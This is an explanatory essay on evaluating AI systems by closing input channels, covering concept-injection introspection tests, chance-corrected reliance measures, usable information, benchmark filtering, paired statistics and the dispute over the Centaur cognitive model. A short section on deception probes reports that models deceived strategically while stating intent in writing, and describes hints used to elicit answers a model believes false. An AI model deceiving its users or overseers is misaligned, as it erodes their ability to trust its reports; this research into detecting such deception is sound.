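When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time. If it had partial access to the injected concept, its mistakes would probably be related to that concept. Correct naming also dropped sharply when the injection stopped before the model began its answer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but cannot reliably identify what it is.

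Their controls revealed a tendency to say "yes" that Lindsey's unrelated questions would have missed. They kept the story about injected thoughts but asked whether another model had received one. At many layers, the models said "yes" to this as often as they did when asked about themselves. Even at one of Qwen's best layers, an injection made it report feeling that it had hands 29% of the time, and agree 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported its own injections more often than either of these, so some of its detection is real, but the raw rates overstate how much.

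*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that, for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, both a direction and its exact opposite triggered detection in Gemma 3 27B. This is further evidence against a simple bias towards "yes", because if injections worked only by pushing the model in one direction that favors "yes", reversing an injection should push it towards "no".

The ability seems to depend on training done after the basic language model is complete. The basic version of Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials that had one and 42.3% of trials that did not. The finished version had no false alarms but detected 10.8% of injections at the strength used for this comparison. Removing an internal direction associated with refusing requests raised detection to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. Apparently, the finished model failed to report some injections because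 it had learned to deny having thoughts.

Singh and colleagues accept that injection closes the text channel but object that "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. They added a condition that disturbed the model through its prompt alone, with lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi." Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported injected thoughts on these trials.

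That first version offered no option for a manipulated prompt, which partly forced the wrong answer. When the researchers added the option, Llama performed near chance and still favored "injection", while Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. These models may have been detecting irregularity in general.

The objection narrows the claim but doesn't refute it. When the prompt is the same in every trial, a higher rate of reports under injection shows that the model is sensitive to an internal change, but not that it represents that change as a fact about itself. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could output "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large. Such a rule would pass the test, though few people would call it introspection.

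### Text-only controls for internal detectors

Researchers also train probes to detect deception from a model's activations. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that when models of the time deceived strategically, they usually stated their intention in writing, so a detector could catch them from the text alone. A probe that succeeds on such transcripts may have learned only to recognize that writing. The natural control is a classifier trained on the text of the same examples, without the activations.

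Another approach is to build examples in which the text can't reveal the answer. *Telling FIBS* (2026) starts with multiple-choice questions on which a model picks the same letter ten times out of ten. The experimenters then add a hint that pressures the model into giving a different letter, and they treat that answer as a statement the model believes to be false. They discard responses that mention the answer key. Anyone using this method also has to include hints in the honest examples, or a probe could succeed by detecting the hint.

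Ben-Levi and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a vision model's answer depended on the image, and their results show how much a text-only control can matter. For comparison, they trained Naive Bayes, a simple text classifier, on the words of the responses. The matched pairs are responses to two wordings of the same question. These are the accuracies on three benchmarks combined.

| Training examples | Model | Linear probe | Text classifier |
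|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Ovis2.5-2B | 72.2% | 64.9% |
| Matched pairs | Qwen3-VL-32B | 61.2% | 52.2% |
| All examples | Ovis2.5-2B | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| All examples | Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.0% | 72.8% |

With all the examples, the Naive Bayes text classifier did better than the probe, so the probe's accuracy was no evidence that it had found anything beyond wording. With matched pairs, the probe did better on every benchmark, though in one case only by 68.00% to 66.67%. That is some evidence of a signal beyond the words. But Naive Bayes largely ignores word order, and a stronger text classifier might match the probe.

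The study's highest scores came from probes given the difference between the model's activations with and without the image. These scores may be partly circular, because the researchers labeled the examples by comparing the model's responses with and without the image, and the difference in activations may reflect the same comparison. A fair text-only control for these probes would receive both responses.

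## Turning the results into a measure of reliance

These tests usually produce two scores for the same task, one with every channel open and one with a channel closed. Suppose a model gets 70% of five-option questions right with the image and 50% without it. Random guessing would get 20%. Testers can summarise this result in three ways.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | full − closed | 20 points |
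| Retained share | closed / full | 71% |
| Retained share, corrected for chance | (closed − chance) / (full − chance) | 60% |

The correction assumes that the model either answers a question correctly without guessing or picks evenly at random among the options. If it answers a share *k* of the questions correctly without guessing, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*) × 20%. A score of 70% then means *k* is 62.5%, and a score of 50% means *k* is 37.5%, which is 60% as large.

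The size of the drop doesn't account for the starting score. A fall from 95% to 75% is 20 points, and so is a fall from 40% to 20%, but if chance is 20%, the first system can still do most of the task while the second is guessing. By the raw retained share, the second system appears to have kept half its ability. Subtracting chance from the scores before and after the fall gives corrected shares of 73% for the first system and 0% for the second.

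The corrected share becomes unstable when the full score is close to chance. With a full score of 25% and a closed score of 22%, the share is 40%, but two more points on the closed score would double it. All three measures also hide changes that cancel out. A drop of zero can mean that no answers changed, or that 50 went from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right.

Correcting for chance changes the results Asadi and colleagues reported for models answering image questions without seeing the images. Both benchmarks below have five options per question. The raw shares are in brackets.

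| | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 57% (71%) | 52% (67%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% (71%) | 64% (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25% (47%) | 31% (49%) |

Like other blind tests, these shares may understate how much a model uses the image when it has one.

### Counting in bits

Accuracy doesn't measure confidence, so a model that gives the right answer a probability of 51% scores the same as one that gives it 99%. Information theory has a measure that depends on this probability, called *surprise*. If a model gives the right answer probability *p*, its surprise is −log₂ *p* bits, which is 0 when *p* is 100%, 1 at 50% and 2 at 25%.

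Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the *usable information* in an input X about an answer Y as

I(X → Y) = H(Y | nothing) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | nothing) is the lowest average surprise that any model in a chosen family can reach without the input, and H(Y | X) is the lowest that any of them can reach with it. The amount of usable information depends on the family. In classical information theory, an encrypted message contains as much information as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. A text classifier can't decrypt it, so for a family of text classifiers the usable information is close to zero.

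Take questions with two equally common answers, "yes" and "no", and suppose the wording points to the right one 80% of the time. With no input, the best a model can do is give each answer 50%, for a surprise of 1 bit. With the wording, it should give 80% to the answer the wording points to. Its average surprise is then

0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.722 bits

so the wording contains 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits of usable information. Now suppose that a model with the image as well is right 95% of the time and gives its answers 95%. Its average surprise is 0.286 bits, so the wording and image together contain 0.714 bits. The wording supplies 39% of that, although its chance-corrected share of the accuracy is 67%. The two figures differ because bits give more credit than accuracy does for getting from fairly sure to nearly certain.

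*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) added a version of the measure for single items, which is the surprise without the input minus the surprise with it. In the example, this is 0.678 bits when the wording points to the right answer and −1.322 bits when it points to a wrong one. A tester can use these values to find questions whose answers a side channel reveals. A strongly negative value sometimes means that the question is mislabelled.

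To estimate usable information, the tester fine-tunes one copy of a model on the real inputs and another on empty ones, then subtracts the first copy's average log loss on new examples from the second's. Overconfidence distorts the estimate. If the first copy is right 80% of the time but always assigns 99% probability to its answer, its average loss is 1.34 bits. When the second copy's loss is 1 bit, the estimate is −0.34 bits. The true value cannot be negative, because the model family has to include models that ignore the input. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models on SNLI for ten rounds, the estimates were lowest at the end, while accuracy was only slightly below its peak.

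Their figures for the language model BERT show how much of the SNLI answer is in each part of the input. The figures are averages over the three labels, and a perfect prediction would score about 1.58 bits.

| Input | Usable information |
|---|---|
| Premise only | 0.00 bits |
| Hypothesis only | 0.57 bits |
| Both, with the words shuffled | 1.11 bits |
| Both | 1.19 bits |

The premise is worthless alone but adds 0.62 bits to the hypothesis. This is its *conditional* usable information. If B is the side channel and X the intended input, it is

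I(X → Y | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B and X)

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduced this form because subtracting two separate measurements can mislead. Suppose the wording settles 75% of yes-or-no questions and gives no information about the rest, while the image settles 25%. Measured separately, they provide 0.75 and 0.25 bits. These measurements are the same whether the image settles exactly the questions that the wording leaves open, which adds 0.25 bits, or questions that the wording had already settled, which adds nothing.

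The conditional form helps explain why the first layer of the language model ELMo seemed to contain more information about parts of speech than the second. Subtracting what a probe can learn from the word alone leaves 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. The conditional form instead gives both probes the word and measures what each layer adds, which is 0.22 bits for the first and 0.20 for the second. So about half of the apparent gap arose because the second layer had lost information that was already in the word.

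It can also test an explanation for a side channel. In a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that 50 potentially offensive words contained 0.490 bits about the label, out of 0.724 for the whole text. The words still added 0.482 bits when the text's sentiment was already known, so negative tone explains almost none of their value.

### What the question adds to the options

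Usable information describes a dataset and a family of models. To study one particular model, a tester can use that model's own probabilities. Cho, So and Lee (2026), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, do this for multiple-choice tests with a score for each option *x*:

score = [log P(*x* | question, options) − log P(*x* | options)] / −log P(*x* | options)

This is the share of the surprise about *x* that the question removes. Suppose a model gives option A 60% and option B 10% when it sees only the options, then 50% and 40% when it also sees the question. Ordinary scoring picks A. The new method picks B, because the question removed 60% of the surprise about B but made A less likely, giving A a score of −0.36.

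Cho and colleagues also counted how often the gap between a model's top two options came more from the options than from the question. This happened in roughly 20–40% of cases when the prompt listed the options, and 50–60% when the model rated each option as a continuation of the question. When they replaced a wrong answer with "Hello, everyone." in the second format, Llama 3.1 8B chose the phrase on 93% of HellaSwag questions, presumably because it is common. With the new score, the model chose such replacements less than 0.2% of the time.

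The score removes a preference for common phrases, but it also removes legitimate knowledge. A model gets no credit for rejecting an option that is false regardless of the question. The score also picks answers by a different rule from the one the model normally uses, so high accuracy under it shows that the model gets information from the question, but not that the model's ordinary answers depend on the question.

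### Deleting the questions that models answer blind

Another approach is to remove the questions that don't need the closed channel and report the score on the rest. Asadi and colleagues' *B-Clean* filter runs every model under comparison without the images and deletes each question that any of them gets right. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images, filtering with three models left 240 questions.

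Much of that loss could be luck. A random guesser gets a five-option question wrong 80% of the time, and three independent guessers all get it wrong 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time. Removing every question that at least one of them got right would leave about 533 questions and delete the other 509, even if every question required the image. The table compares this figure with two others for each benchmark. The third row uses the models' actual accuracy without images but assumes that their successes were independent of one another.

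| | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,042 | 2,000 | 1,730 |
| Left by three random guessers | 533 | 1,024 | 730 |
| Left at the actual accuracies, if unrelated | 219 | 354 | 251 |
| Actually left | 240 | 514 | 428 |
| GPT-5.1 with images, before and after | 61.5% → 15.4% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 76.0% → 67.1% |

On MicroVQA, the questions one model answered correctly were almost unrelated to those the others answered correctly, which suggests that luck and each model's own tendencies played a large part. On the other two benchmarks, the models' correct answers overlapped more, as one would expect if the questions contained giveaways that several models could use.

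Even with the images, GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% chance rate on the MicroVQA questions left after filtering. It got about 37 right, while guessing would get 48 on average. That difference could be chance, but the filter also pushes scores down. A model that ignores images and always gives the same answer to the same question would get some questions right by luck, and the filter would delete those. It would then score 0% on the remaining questions, with or without images. A model that guessed afresh each time would score 20%. Real models are somewhere between these two.

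This is a selection effect. The filter keeps questions because the models got them wrong, and models get questions wrong for many reasons besides needing the image, such as a very difficult question or a faulty answer key. If the percentages and the counts come from the same runs, GPT-5.1 got about 75% of the deleted questions right when it had the images. Seeing the images raised its total from 456 right answers to about 641. About 148 of those 185 additional right answers were on questions that the filter deleted, so the filtered score misses about four fifths of the evidence that the images help.

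Asadi and colleagues say that B-Clean scores are only for comparing the models used in the filter. Even that comparison may be unfair, because a model whose guesses vary between runs can get some answers right by luck, while one with stable guesses can't.

The same effect probably explains the 5.21% text-only score on MedQA-MM, the harder medical set. Wang and colleagues made it by keeping 1,000 of 4,432 candidate questions, chosen partly for their difficulty and dependence on the image. A model with no useful information should get at least 20% on five-option questions. This model's answers are wrong so often that ruling out its choice would improve a guesser's odds from 20% to about 24%.

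The usual measures don't work here. The score with all inputs is 26.59%, and the 21-point drop without the image is not good evidence of strong reliance on it. The full score is at most 7 points above chance, and the rest of the drop comes from the text-only score being below chance. The corrected share would be about −220%, which is meaningless. Medical reviewers also looked for the main cause of each of 70 errors on MedQA-MM, and the most common, accounting for 29, was a problem with the question or the data. Selecting questions that models get wrong would tend to gather faulty ones.

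Repeated runs reduce the part due to luck. If the filter deleted a question only when a model got it right in at least 6 of 10 blind runs, a random guesser would cause about 0.6% of questions to be deleted. Three guessers would then delete about 20 of MicroVQA's questions instead of 509. The tester should shuffle the options between runs, since a model that tends to pick option C would otherwise get the same questions right by luck in every run.

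The other remedy is to select the questions with one group of models and measure the results with another. A held-out model hasn't had its own lucky answers removed, so its blind score should be close to chance if the questions need the image. If it scores well above chance, the filter missed some giveaways. Models trained on similar data share some biases, so the held-out ones should preferably come from different developers.

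### How certain the drop is

Comparing the open and closed results question by question, as testers did with the coding agents, also gives a more precise estimate of the drop. Suppose a system gets 70% of 500 questions right with a channel open and 66% with it closed. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a 95% interval for the drop of about −2 to 10 points, so the drop could easily be chance. If 30 answers changed from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, pairing the results by question narrows the interval to about 1.5 to 6.5 points, because the many questions with the same result both times add little uncertainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired comparisons for language models generally.

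Running a model 20 times on each of 500 questions doesn't give 10,000 independent answers. If the model nearly always repeats its answer, the extra runs add almost no information, and a confidence interval that treats them as independent could be less than a quarter of the correct width. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

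A common solution is to resample by item. The tester draws 500 questions at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and keeps all the runs of each question together, along with any paraphrases or edited versions of it. The tester then recalculates the drop, repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples this way and also compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. That comparison should find no difference, so it can catch errors in the analysis.

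A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real. When Wang and colleagues lengthened the wrong options in medical questions, GPT-5.4 lost 1.8 points, with an interval from a loss of 4.3 to a gain of 0.8. This is compatible with no reliance on option length, but also with a loss more than half as large as the 6.6-point average across all the models. A small test will almost always show no significant drop, whatever the system relies on.

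### Showing that a drop is negligible

To show that closing a channel makes little difference, the tester needs an *equivalence test*. Before running the experiment, the tester chooses a margin, the largest change that would still count as negligible. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out both a drop and a gain larger than the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval lies within the margin.

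Equivalence takes more data than people often expect. Suppose the margin is 2 points, closing the channel really has no effect, and 10% of questions change between right and wrong simply because the model's answers vary. With *n* questions, the standard error of the drop is √(0.10/*n*). For an 80% chance of passing the test, the tester needs

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.10 / 0.02² ≈ 2,140 questions

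With 500 questions, the 90% interval would extend about 2.3 points on either side of the result, so the test could not pass even if the observed drop were zero. A margin of 5 points would need only about 340 questions. Averaging ten runs per question in each condition would reduce the required 2,140 questions to about 214 if all the changes came from random variation between runs.

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) used an equivalence test to check whether other questions in the same request affected the answer of Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each option in a list. They decided in advance to treat a change in probability of less than 0.02 as negligible, then sent up to 128 unrelated questions along with the main one. The average probability changed by less than 0.0006, and every 90% interval was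 within ±0.0013, so they could conclude the effect was negligible.

In another test, they added an option similar to the right answer. The log-odds of the right answer against its main rival changed by +0.008, with a 95% interval from −0.019 to 0.035. They describe this as "a null not rejected, not an equivalence", because they had not set an equivalence margin for it.

To detect changes that cancel out in the average, Rajput and colleagues also measured the typical size of the change on individual questions. Because random variation inflates that figure, they ran each condition twice, squared the differences between conditions, and subtracted the squared difference expected from repeats alone. If the squared change between conditions averages 0.09 and random variation accounts for 0.05, the systematic part is 0.04, and its square root gives a typical shift of 0.2.

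For the extra questions, the typical shift in probability was below 0.003. Adding one more option to the list had a much larger effect, typically shifting the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.52 on the two main datasets. A shift of 0.2 turns even odds into 55 to 45. Even an option from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, had an effect of this size. A tester who closes a channel by changing an answer option therefore also needs to make a similar change to an irrelevant option as a negative control.

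## What the results say about competence

Researchers can agree on every score in a closure test and still disagree about what the system can do. This happened with Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people choose in psychology experiments. Its developers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition. Critics then deleted the experiment descriptions from its input and found that it still predicted people's choices well.

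### How Centaur predicts choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected data from 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They wrote out each person's session as text, with the instructions first and then what the person saw, chose and was told on each trial. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on these texts, training it to predict only the person's choices.

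They trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. They compared their model with Llama without fine-tuning and with specialist models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task. As in the previous section, the scores are average surprise, so lower is better, but here they are in natural logarithms instead of bits.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialist models |
|---|---|---|---|
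| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar kind of task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialist models. Centaur beat them in all but one of the familiar experiments where Binz and colleagues could make the comparison.

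### Taking the task away

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) suspected that much of this advantage came from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. Centaur still beat the specialists in experiments that removed the task and kept little more than the person's past choices, but it underperformed in those that kept the task and removed the past choices.

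Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur had best captured human behavior and changed the prompt in three ways. Centaur still beat the specialists on all four tasks when they deleted the instructions, and also when they gave it a false instruction to always answer J. It beat the specialists on two tasks when they deleted everything except the past choices. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand the instructions.

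The false instruction provides little evidence about whether Centaur uses what the participant saw. Centaur is meant to predict a participant's choices, and the rest of the text shows that participant pressing other keys as well as J. A person trying to predict the next choice would ignore the instruction too. The result does count against any claim that Centaur follows instructions. Deleting the instructions has a similar weakness, because the trials themselves reveal much of the task. In one task, they mention trees, gardens and the points each decision earned.

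The result of the test with only past choices is harder to explain away, but it depends on how good the specialists are. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, later ran Centaur on many more tasks, including Liu and Ding's four. Their version with only past choices kept a short statement of the possible answers.

| Task | Full prompt | No instructions | Past choices only | Specialist | Guessing |
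|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding which trees to plant | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Multi-task reinforcement learning | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| Judging a value from several cues | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.94 | 1.92 | 2.20 |
| Finding the best of many related options | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.62 | 2.76 | 3.40 |

On the tree task, the specialist did worse than guessing. Centaur with only past choices did exactly as well as guessing, so it beat the specialist without predicting anything. But on the last task, past choices alone gave Centaur about half of its advantage over guessing, which is evidence that the sequence of choices is informative.

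The specialists may have scored poorly partly because Binz and colleagues fitted each one with a single set of parameters for all participants. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this puts such models at a disadvantage, since researchers usually fit them to individuals. Centaur can adjust to an individual using that person's earlier choices.

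This may also explain why removing the past choices hurts. In one experiment that Xie and Zhu tested this way, people chose between two products using expert ratings. Past choices can show how much weight a person gives each expert, but they are no use without the ratings. In Oh and Gobet's run, Centaur scored 0.06 on this experiment with the full prompt, where lower is better. With only the past choices it scored 0.74, slightly worse than guessing. So if Centaur does worse without the past choices, that doesn't show it wasn't using the ratings.

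### The case for Centaur

Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study. In Centaur's defence, he said that Liu and Ding tested only four tasks and that Centaur still did best with its context intact. But he thought Liu and Ding had done enough to shift the burden of proof. Binz and colleagues had not responded to Live Science's questions about the criticism when the article was published.

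Liu and Ding reported that the full prompt gave significantly better results than any of the altered ones on all four tasks. Centaur therefore either uses some of the deleted material or does worse on prompts unlike those it trained on. Liu and Ding suggest that familiarity may have helped.

Centaur's success on new tasks also counts in its favour, and Liu and Ding's paper does not address it. Oh and Gobet add evidence from 15 experiments that were not in Centaur's training data. Centaur captured 46% of the possible improvement over guessing on these, the same share as on 34 familiar ones. The two sets differ in difficulty, but Centaur clearly hasn't just memorised particular experiments. It could still be relying on a general habit of predicting that people will repeat their choices, since they tend to do that in new experiments too. Testing this would require removing the past choices from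 the new tasks as well.

### Splitting the prompt into four channels

Oh and Gobet treat the instructions, stimuli, feedback and past choices as four separate channels. Their main results come from eight smaller models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which they trained on Centaur's data. They first deleted the instructions. Then they also masked the content of the stimuli and feedback, for instance by replacing a number of points with "some points", but kept the layout of each trial. Finally, they removed that layout too, leaving the past choices. The masked versions included a short statement of the possible answers.

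Their measure, *retention*, is the chance-corrected share from the previous section, applied to surprise instead of accuracy. The table gives their averages over 27 experiments. They also list Centaur's own scores for each experiment, which readers can use to calculate the last two columns.

| Prompt | Smaller models, mean | Centaur, mean | Centaur, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions deleted | 84% | 89% | 94% |
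| Content masked | −12% | −23% | 47% |
| Past choices only | −26% | −26% | 25% |

Oh and Gobet attribute 75.7% of the total loss to the content of the stimuli and feedback, and only 12.5% to the instructions. They conclude that neither past choices nor the layout of the trials is enough.

The median for Centaur supports the first conclusion, since past choices alone preserve only a quarter of its advantage in a typical experiment. But the means overstate the loss. In one learning experiment, Centaur scored 0.50 with the full prompt and 2.07 with the content masked, which is worse than the 0.69 that guessing would score. Its retention was (0.69 − 2.07) / (0.69 − 0.50), or about −730%. Leaving out this experiment would raise Centaur's mean retention with past choices alone from −26% to about zero. In about a third of the experiments, past choices alone preserved at least half of its advantage.

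A score of 2.07 means that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of 13%, when an even guess would have given it 50%. Centaur made confident predictions that were wrong, which missing information alone doesn't explain. Perhaps it took the placeholders for real stimuli. Oh and Gobet give the same explanation for two experiments in which the models did better with the trials removed entirely than with their content masked. The 75.7% therefore probably partly reflects the unfamiliar input. The 12.5% may be too low, because the instructions were removed first and the remaining text could make up for them.

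Training a small model from scratch on past choices alone would help separate these effects. The prompts would be familiar to the model, and the score would measure how much the past choices can predict. Training would also take little compute, since Oh and Gobet trained each of their models on a single graphics processor in 3 to 49 hours.

### Whether the ability must survive without the cue

People would still disagree about what counts as competence if the measurements were better. One view is that a system is competent at a task only if it can do it without the side channel.

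This view is most convincing when the cue will be missing in the cases that matter. Suppose a program looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube to drain the air, so many of a hospital's X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a tube. A program that detects tubes could score well on those images, but it would miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

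If the question is instead whether the tube is in the right place, a program has to look at the tube, and erasing it would make the question impossible to answer. Whether the tube is a shortcut therefore depends on the claim being tested.

Closing a side channel can also make a task harder in some other way, and then a lower score may not show that the competence is missing. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) discusses a dispute about puzzles in which one string of letters changes and the solver has to change another in the same way. Language models did well on these, but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet so that the models couldn't rely on its familiar order. The researchers took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Other researchers replied that the new puzzles also required counting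 positions in the shuffled alphabet, which the models did badly without a programming tool. People can look back at the printed alphabet, so counting is less of an obstacle for them. Numbering the letters would help with counting without giving away the analogy, so it would be a simple way to test which side is right.

### When a test hides an ability

The puzzle dispute depends on the distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behavior meets the standard for a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or fail despite having it because of nerves. Firestone (2020) argued for applying the distinction when comparing people and machines. *Prompting is not a substitute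 for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) summarises the argument as saying that a fair comparison has to control the conditions for both.

There is good evidence that test conditions can hide abilities. In one study that Millière and Rathkopf describe, people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher gave models a few examples in the prompt, they did at least as well as the people.

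A model's results can also depend on how it has to answer. Asking a model which of two sentences is better English often gives worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigns to them, for example to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example from a test of whether a model can keep track of someone's false belief. A model that couldn't answer in the required format could still show this ability in the probabilities it gave to different continuations.

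Extra computation can have the same effect. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model that can repeat an internal processing step as often as the tester allows. In one test, the model had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks into jars and had to get larger jars. It preferred "jars" after a few steps, but the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. A tester who allowed only a few steps would have missed the model's ability.

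Defining competence as meeting a standard under ideal conditions works only if those conditions exclude anything that supplies the answer. Clever Hans met the standard for arithmetic whenever he could see a questioner who knew the answer, so anyone who called those conditions ideal would have to say he could do arithmetic.

Similarly, giving the brain-to-text systems the correct previous words helped just as much with noise as with brain recordings, so their worse performance without those words isn't evidence that the test hid an ability. Anyone who claims that removing an aid hid an ability should give the same aid to a system that can't have the ability. If that system improves just as much, the aid is supplying the answers.

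### When a reliable cue counts

On a third view, competence depends on the conditions in which people will use the system. A cue that is always available in those conditions and reliably points to the right answer can be a legitimate part of the competence. Doctors use a patient's age and history this way.

Centaur's use of past choices fits this description when the task is to predict the next choice in an ongoing experiment, because the earlier choices are available and carry information about the person. Oh and Gobet accept that models like Centaur exploit statistical regularities, but argue that these regularities reflect the structure of the tasks.

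Oh and Gobet tested this by shuffling the order of earlier trials. In one experiment, people judged which of three objects was the odd one out, and the order of the trials carried no information. Shuffling barely changed the fine-tuned models' predictions. In another, people chose between money now and money later, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Shuffling changed the predictions there, as it should. A model that just repeated the latest choice would probably have failed the first test. But they ran only one test of each kind, and the predictions in the second may have changed partly because shuffling created sequences that could never have occurred in training.

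A cue can be reliable on average but useless when the right choice changes. Suppose a person makes 100 choices between two slot machines and switches once, after the better machine stops paying. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the rule makes the choices itself, it never switches, so it doesn't learn from rewards.

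Namazova and colleagues used a task like this to test whether Centaur can simulate a participant and not only predict one. One machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds reversed after 50 trials. They fed Centaur its own choices instead of a person's. In some runs, it kept choosing the first machine after the reversal, while in others it seemed to switch at random. Llama without fine-tuning predicted choices less accurately than Centaur but adapted more naturally when it played. The choices the models had to predict came from a simple learning model, not from people, so this part of the study doesn't compare Centaur directly with human behavior.

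They also tested a task in which people explore unfamiliar options more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur did not reproduce this difference. But in simulations of the same kind of task, Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points to people's 52.78, passed an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points, and explored to a similar degree. The two groups measured different features of the behavior, and similar earnings don't require similar strategies. On a card-sorting task that was not in Centaur's training data, Namazova and colleagues found that it made many more errors than people.

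A tester who adopts the third view should therefore specify the conditions of use before running the test, and include the rare cases in which the cue stops working. There is good evidence that Centaur can predict a person's next choice when given their earlier ones, especially in familiar kinds of experiment. The evidence that it can replace a participant is mixed. To be a theory of how people think, it would have to identify the process that produces the choices as well as predict them accurately. Millière and Rathkopf are right that a machine can be competent at addition without adding as people do, but a model of human addition has to get the human method right.

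### What to test after each outcome

Centaur's results include all four outcomes in the table. With any of these outcomes, the rest of the system may compensate for what the tester removed, or the altered input may disrupt the system.

| Outcome, with an example from Centaur | Possible explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| **The score holds.** Tree task without instructions: 0.49 before and after | The system doesn't need the channel. Another channel carries the same information. The closure failed. | Close the other suspected channels at the same time. Run the closure on a system known to depend on the channel. |
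| **The score falls partly.** Task with many related options, past choices only: about half of the advantage over guessing remains | The system needs the channel for some items. It combines the channel with others. The altered input disrupts it. | Check which items changed. Alter something irrelevant in the same way. Train a new system on the altered input. |
| **The score collapses to chance.** Tree task, past choices only: 0.69, the same as guessing | The system lacks the competence. The closure removed information that the intended route needs. The test hides a real ability. | See whether a competent person can still do the task. Restore the suspected aid in a form that can't give away the answer, and give it to a system without the ability too. |
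| **The score drops below chance.** Learning experiment with content masked: 2.07, where guessing scores 0.69 | A remaining cue points to the wrong answer. The system is confident without good reason. The tester selected items that models get wrong, or counted refusals as errors. | See which wrong answers the system prefers. Measure accuracy and confidence separately. Repeat the test on newly chosen items, and count refusals separately. |
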